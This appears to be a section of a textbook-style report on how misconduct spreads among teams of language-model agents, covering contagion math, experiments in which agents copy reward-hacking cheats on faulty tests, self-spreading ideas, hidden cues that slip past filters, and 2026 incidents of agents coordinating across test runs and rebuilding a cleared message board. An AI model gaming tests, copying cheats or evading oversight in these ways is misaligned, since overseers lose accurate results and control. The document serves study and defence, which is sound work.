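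## Can one member's misconduct turn the others?

One member's misconduct can lead others to misbehave, at least among language-model agents. In some experiments, nearly every agent that saw a teammate cheat then cheated too. In others, using a different model or adding a short warning almost completely stopped the spread.

Misconduct that spreads is the hardest case for most of the defences described so far, because they work only while at most f members are compromised. Seven of Castro and Liskov's replicas, for example, can withstand two compromised ones, because any two quorums of five share at least three replicas. But if one compromised replica recruits two others, the team exceeds the limit that the proof assumes. All three shared replicas may then be compromised, and the team can approve two conflicting requests.

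Recruiting an agent into misconduct is also more serious than persuading it of a wrong answer, because the recruited agent abandons the procedure and may recruit others. An agent misled by a liar still follows the procedure, and a better argument may correct it.

### When misconduct grows

Suppose each compromised member shows its work to c new teammates, and each of them copies the misconduct with probability p. The average number of recruits per compromised member is then

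R = c · p.

With six contacts and p = 0.1, R is 0.6. The first member recruits 0.6 others on average, they recruit 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 compromised members, including the first. With p = 0.3, R is 1.8, and five steps of copying bring the total to about 41. Misconduct therefore tends to grow when R is above one and die out when it is below one. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives the equivalent rule that an idea tends to spread if agents meet more than 1/p others. Niu and colleagues' upper limit on links per agent follows the same reasoning.

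The threshold matters most in large networks. In the team of seven, a compromised member needs only two recruits to break the guarantee. If all six teammates see its work once, the chance that it gets at least two recruits is 11 per cent when p is 0.1, even though R is then well below one, and 58 per cent when p is 0.3.

The calculation leaves out the honest work that agents also see. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, include it for programming agents that learn from one another's code. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Suppose each agent reads k submissions that passed the tests, and a small share x of all passing submissions are cheats. The agent then sees a cheat with a probability of about k·x and copies it with probability θ. If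 honest attempts pass at a rate u, the share of cheats in the next round is about k·x·θ/u, so

R = k · θ / u.

With five submissions to read and a 10 per cent chance of copying, R is 0.63 on easy problems, which honest agents solve 80 per cent of the time, and 1.67 on hard ones, which they solve 30 per cent of the time. Hu and colleagues observed this pattern in chains of agents that each learned from the one before. Across all problems, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On hard problems, cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater had left, and it grew among agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comments justifying the cheat also became more common and more persuasive.

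*Corrupting Ties* (2026) found that dense connections limited how far a bias planted in one agent spread, perhaps because each agent also heard from many unbiased neighbours. A biased agent at the centre of a network had far more influence than one at the edge. Abedini and colleagues found the same pattern with stubborn agents in star-shaped networks.

### Cheating on a faulty test

The most detailed evidence comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agent sessions on six commercial models. Vaid fixed the design and analysis of each experiment in advance. Every agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests had a wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or write special cases for them, and told them to stop and explain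 if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could report the error or submit a correct program that failed the test. Cheating meant getting past the test anyway, for instance with a program that gave the wrong answer for that one input.

In most of the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. Software labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. These are the main results for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used most:

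| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before anyone had submitted work | 33% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, with an accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| With an accepted cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| With a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged | 34% |

The 33 per cent of agents in the second row who cheated did so without seeing any other agent cheat. Vaid traced their cheating to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents that read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not read it.

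The contrast between 94 and 4 per cent probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because it comes from live teams. Some problems may have prompted more cheating than others, and agents working on those would have been more likely both to see a cheat and to cheat anyway. Vaid therefore also tested agents with planted records, and the effect was still very large. Adding a single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent with gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 per cent with gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent with gpt-5.6-terra.

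Rejecting the cheat helped less than one might expect, because the record still showed it to everyone. In the last row of the table, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat in the record cheated as well.

#### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours' previous round. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Cheating among the other 191 rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

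The planted cheater had only six neighbours, whereas 11 per cent of 191 agents is about 21, so most of the early cheats must have started independently. Seeing honest teammates fail may have prompted them. In another of Vaid's experiments, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none when the record was empty. Cheating therefore spread through the networks from several starting points, which makes these results weaker evidence about what one bad member can do alone.

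The rise to 30 per cent also comes from a single programming problem. On the second problem that Vaid gave to networks, all 3,055 agent sessions followed the rule, so a planted cheater was evidently not enough to start an outbreak there.

#### Who resisted, and what carried over

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, so its true rate of cheating in this setting is probably below 4 per cent. Since it was the only Anthropic model in the study, the result does not show which part of its training led it to behave differently.

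The habit of cheating persisted within a conversation but hardly carried beyond it. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

Honest agents could also slow the spread of cheating by warning the others. In the networks, warnings that the test was faulty held cheating at 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without them. In a smaller team with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A warning was much less effective once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, with 82 per cent of agents still cheating, compared with 20 per cent when the same cheat had no label.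 Warnings in the team chat made a difference, but a note in the record above an honest agent's code made almost none.

### Permission or a method?

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. Other members may take an accepted cheat as a sign that the team tolerates cheating, whatever the instructions forbid. Or they may learn a method from it, since every honest program failed and the cheat was the only example of code that passed.

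The label experiments favour permission as the explanation. They kept the code the same and changed only its status, and agents copied an accepted cheat much more often than one that was rejected, unlabelled or later reversed. The sentence about acceptance also increased cheating when there was no code to copy. Agents often cited the acceptance as their reason, although a model's stated reasons can differ from the causes of its behaviour. In a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, Vaid measured internal activity on a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating was allowed). The model scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without labels.

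But permission can't be the whole explanation. After the audit reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68 per cent of agents still copied the cheat, about ten times the rate among lone agents. Lone agents also cheated more often when they saw a working cheat with no author or label, in 12 of 60 cases instead of 4. Telling them that an accepted teammate had written it made no further difference in that experiment.

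One member's cheating probably influences the others both by suggesting that cheating is allowed and by showing them how to do it. A system should label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, as Vaid recommends, so that members don't take an accepted cheat as permission. Keeping them from learning the method would also require removing rejected cheats from the shared record, which Vaid did not test.

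Some agents may also have taken the visible test to define the task. A note that the test was faulty cut copying from 86 to 44 per cent with gpt-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 per cent with gpt-5.6-luna.

### Which models copy

Hu and colleagues trained small open models on programming problems and rewarded any program that passed a flawed automated test, until the models preferred tricking the test to solving the problem. One of these models usually added a file that made failed tests appear as passes, and another usually ended the test program early. The researchers then showed the cheating models' code to 14 other models. The table gives the percentage of new submissions that contained a confirmed cheat for seven of those 14.

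| Model | After 3 examples with the added file | After 10 examples with the added file | After 10 examples that end the test early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 84.9 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 76.5 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2 | 40.9 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1 | 17.4 | 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

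A weak agent can therefore corrupt a much stronger one. Hu and colleagues suggest that the added file spread more easily because it looked like ordinary testing equipment. They also point out that a model can score low because it was unwilling to cheat or because it was unable to recognise and use the trick.

A model's supplier does not reliably predict whether it will copy misconduct. Claude Opus 4.7 copied far more than GPT-5.5 here, while in Vaid's experiments OpenAI's models copied and Claude Opus 5.5 did not. A good first result is not a reliable predictor either. GPT-5.5 was less resistant than the table suggests, because after ten examples with the added file, it cheated in about a quarter of the cases where its first attempt failed and it received the error report.

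Misconduct can also spread between members with different jobs. When the cheating agents wrote plans instead of code, honest programmers sometimes carried out the cheats in those plans. Several coordinating agents, which chose programmers partly by their past results, gave more work to the cheater than to an untrained version of the same model. A trust score based on the flawed test would also favor the cheater.

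Having a separate agent review the code cut the number of delivered cheats with every model tested, in several cases to nearly zero. However, even the best reviewers rejected some genuine solutions, and most let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the flawed test.

### Ideas that carry instructions to spread

A cheat spreads because it is useful, but Papadopoulos and colleagues studied ideas that include an instruction to pass them on. They used an automated search to find persuasive versions, ranging from harmless ones, such as a devotion to whales, to harmful ones, such as the belief that AI should dominate people. In one test, one agent with such an idea could message five others working on a shared programming project. In another, agents met in pairs and did not retain their conversation after each meeting, so an idea survived only if an agent had written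 it into a file.

Ideas spread in both tests, sometimes over many meetings, but harmful ones spread less readily, and some models resisted completely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed the material from its own files and warned its partner. More capable models tended to resist better, with exceptions such as GPT-5.4, which was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

The simplest and most effective defence was a paragraph in the agents' standing instructions warning them about ideas that promote their own spread. It made the agents almost totally immune, even when the researchers searched for ideas that could overcome it, and warned agents often persuaded their partners to delete the idea. Papadopoulos and colleagues also failed to make purely verbal ideas spread on a simulated social network, and found no very successful case on a real one. They conclude that the risk is real but currently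 limited.

Vaid's warnings were less reliable, perhaps because they arrived during the work, when agents had to weigh them against evidence that cheating worked. A rule in the standing instructions isn't enough by itself, since all of Vaid's agents had one. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) found that when agents drifted towards antisocial behaviour in repeated games, repeating their original instructions often made the problem worse. A warning about teammates' influence may work better than a reminder of the rules, but none of these studies compared the two directly.

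A warning is also unlikely to help if the agents have nothing to notice. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a liking for a number that its model associates with a particular animal. The agent passed messages down a chain of six, and the later agents named that animal more often, although no message in the analysed conversations mentioned the animal. Similar hidden cues could make other agents answer less truthfully.

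A filter that checks messages for harmful content would miss this influence. However, the effect weakened with each step along the chain, and the experiments used small models. The hidden associations are also specific to each model, so a team of different models should be harder to influence this way.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in security tests had coordinated across separate test runs and acted against real targets outside the tests. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, draws four lessons from these events and an earlier espionage case.

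Anderson's main lesson is that safe members don't guarantee a safe group. In the espionage case, human attackers divided a harmful job into parts that looked harmless to the agents carrying them out. Anderson also warns that copies of a model may go wrong together, that groups that escape control may tend to have more ambitious goals than single agents, and that training agents to cooperate may make them collude. As Anderson acknowledges, the evidence on ambition is mixed, because the agents in the OpenAI incident kept to the modest aim of finding the answers to their tests.

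Some of those agents gave their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue, much as Vaid's agents cited acceptance. But it is unclear how much they influenced one another, because an agent was unlikely to find the others' messages unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The messages may mainly have reached agents inclined to misbehave.

Anderson distinguishes misconduct that spreads between agents from misconduct with a common cause in their surroundings, such as a document they all read. The threshold R = 1 does not apply to a common cause, which can turn every copy of a model at once even if the copies never communicate. Cutting links between agents would not help, and a monitor running on the same model might fail too. Anderson therefore recommends monitors from a different model family.

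### Restoring members on a schedule

Computer scientists addressed faults that move between computers long before language models. *How To Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) considers an intruder that controls up to a fixed fraction of a network's computers at any moment but can move between them and eventually reach them all. Limiting the total number of computers ever compromised does not work against such an intruder, so their method limits how many are compromised at the same time.

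When the network detects an infected computer, it restarts the machine with a fresh copy of its program from memory the intruder can't change. The network must restore computers at least as fast as the intruder infects them, or the intruder will eventually control them all. The spread calculation leads to the same requirement. If a compromised agent shows its work to two new teammates each round and each copies it with probability 0.1, it recruits an average of 0.2 teammates per round. Restoring every agent at least once every four rounds keeps R, the average number of teammates a compromised agent recruits before it is restored, at or below 0.8.

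Restarting does not undo the theft of information. Suppose seven computers each hold a share of a password, and any three shares reveal it. An intruder that controls two computers at a time could collect four shares by moving to two others. Ostrovsky and Yung have the computers regularly replace all the shares with new ones for the same password and erase the old ones. Two old shares and two new ones then reveal nothing, but the protection fails if the honest computers can't erase their old shares.

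The weak point of this plan is detection, because a compromised computer may behave correctly until it attacks. In *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, Castro and Liskov therefore restore every replica of their service at regular intervals, including those nobody suspects. They stagger the restarts so that most replicas keep working. A restarted replica gets new cryptographic keys, checks its stored data and replaces damaged parts with verified copies from the others.

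The service can survive any number of faults over its lifetime if fewer than a third of the replicas become faulty within one "window of vulnerability". In tests, windows as short as two to ten minutes had little effect on response times. With four replicas and a ten-minute window, the service could in principle survive more than 100 compromises in a day, as long as no two came within ten minutes of each other.

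Restoration relies on three parts that the intruder can't tamper with: a timer that forces the restart, a small recovery program in read-only memory and a separate chip that protects each replica's private key. It also doesn't remove the weakness that let the intruder in, so a fast attacker could return at once.

### A clean state for a language-model agent

The closest equivalent for a language-model agent is to end its conversation at regular intervals and start a new one from approved instructions. Vaid's result with fresh agents suggests that this removes much of the habit of cheating. Regular restarts also act earlier than a system such as DynaTrust, which replaces an agent only after its trust score has fallen.

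An agent can still pick up harmful goals in a new conversation, though, if it can read what an earlier session left behind. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* that these goals can pass to later sessions through the agent's memory notes and, when researchers remove the memory tool, through ordinary files.

In Papadopoulos and colleagues' paired meetings, the agents lost their conversations but kept their files, so the meetings in effect tested partial restoration. The most important file was one that each agent could edit and that became part of its instructions in the next session. Agents that stored the idea there passed it on in 55 per cent of meetings, compared with 17 per cent for those that stored it in other files. By the 1/p rule, the idea needs about two contacts per agent to spread in the first case and about six in the second. Making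 the instructions file read-only could therefore prevent many outbreaks without erasing anything else, although an attacker would probably adapt its message to the files that agents can still edit.

The team's shared record needs restoring too, because restarting agents doesn't help if every new one reads the document that corrupted the last. A fresh agent that opens a record still containing an accepted cheat is in the same position as the agents that cheated 94 per cent of the time. Anderson reports that OpenAI cleared the agents' improvised message board without noticing what it was, and that the agents later set it up again. Clearing the board had not removed their reason for using it.

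The main practical difficulty is deciding what to keep. Castro and Liskov's replicas hold identical data, so a restarted one can check its copy against the others. A language-model agent's notes have no correct copy elsewhere, and they may contain both a useful discovery and a justification for cheating. A team could keep programs that pass hidden tests and discard the comments and notes, but it would lose the reasons for its decisions and any warnings that honest agents left.
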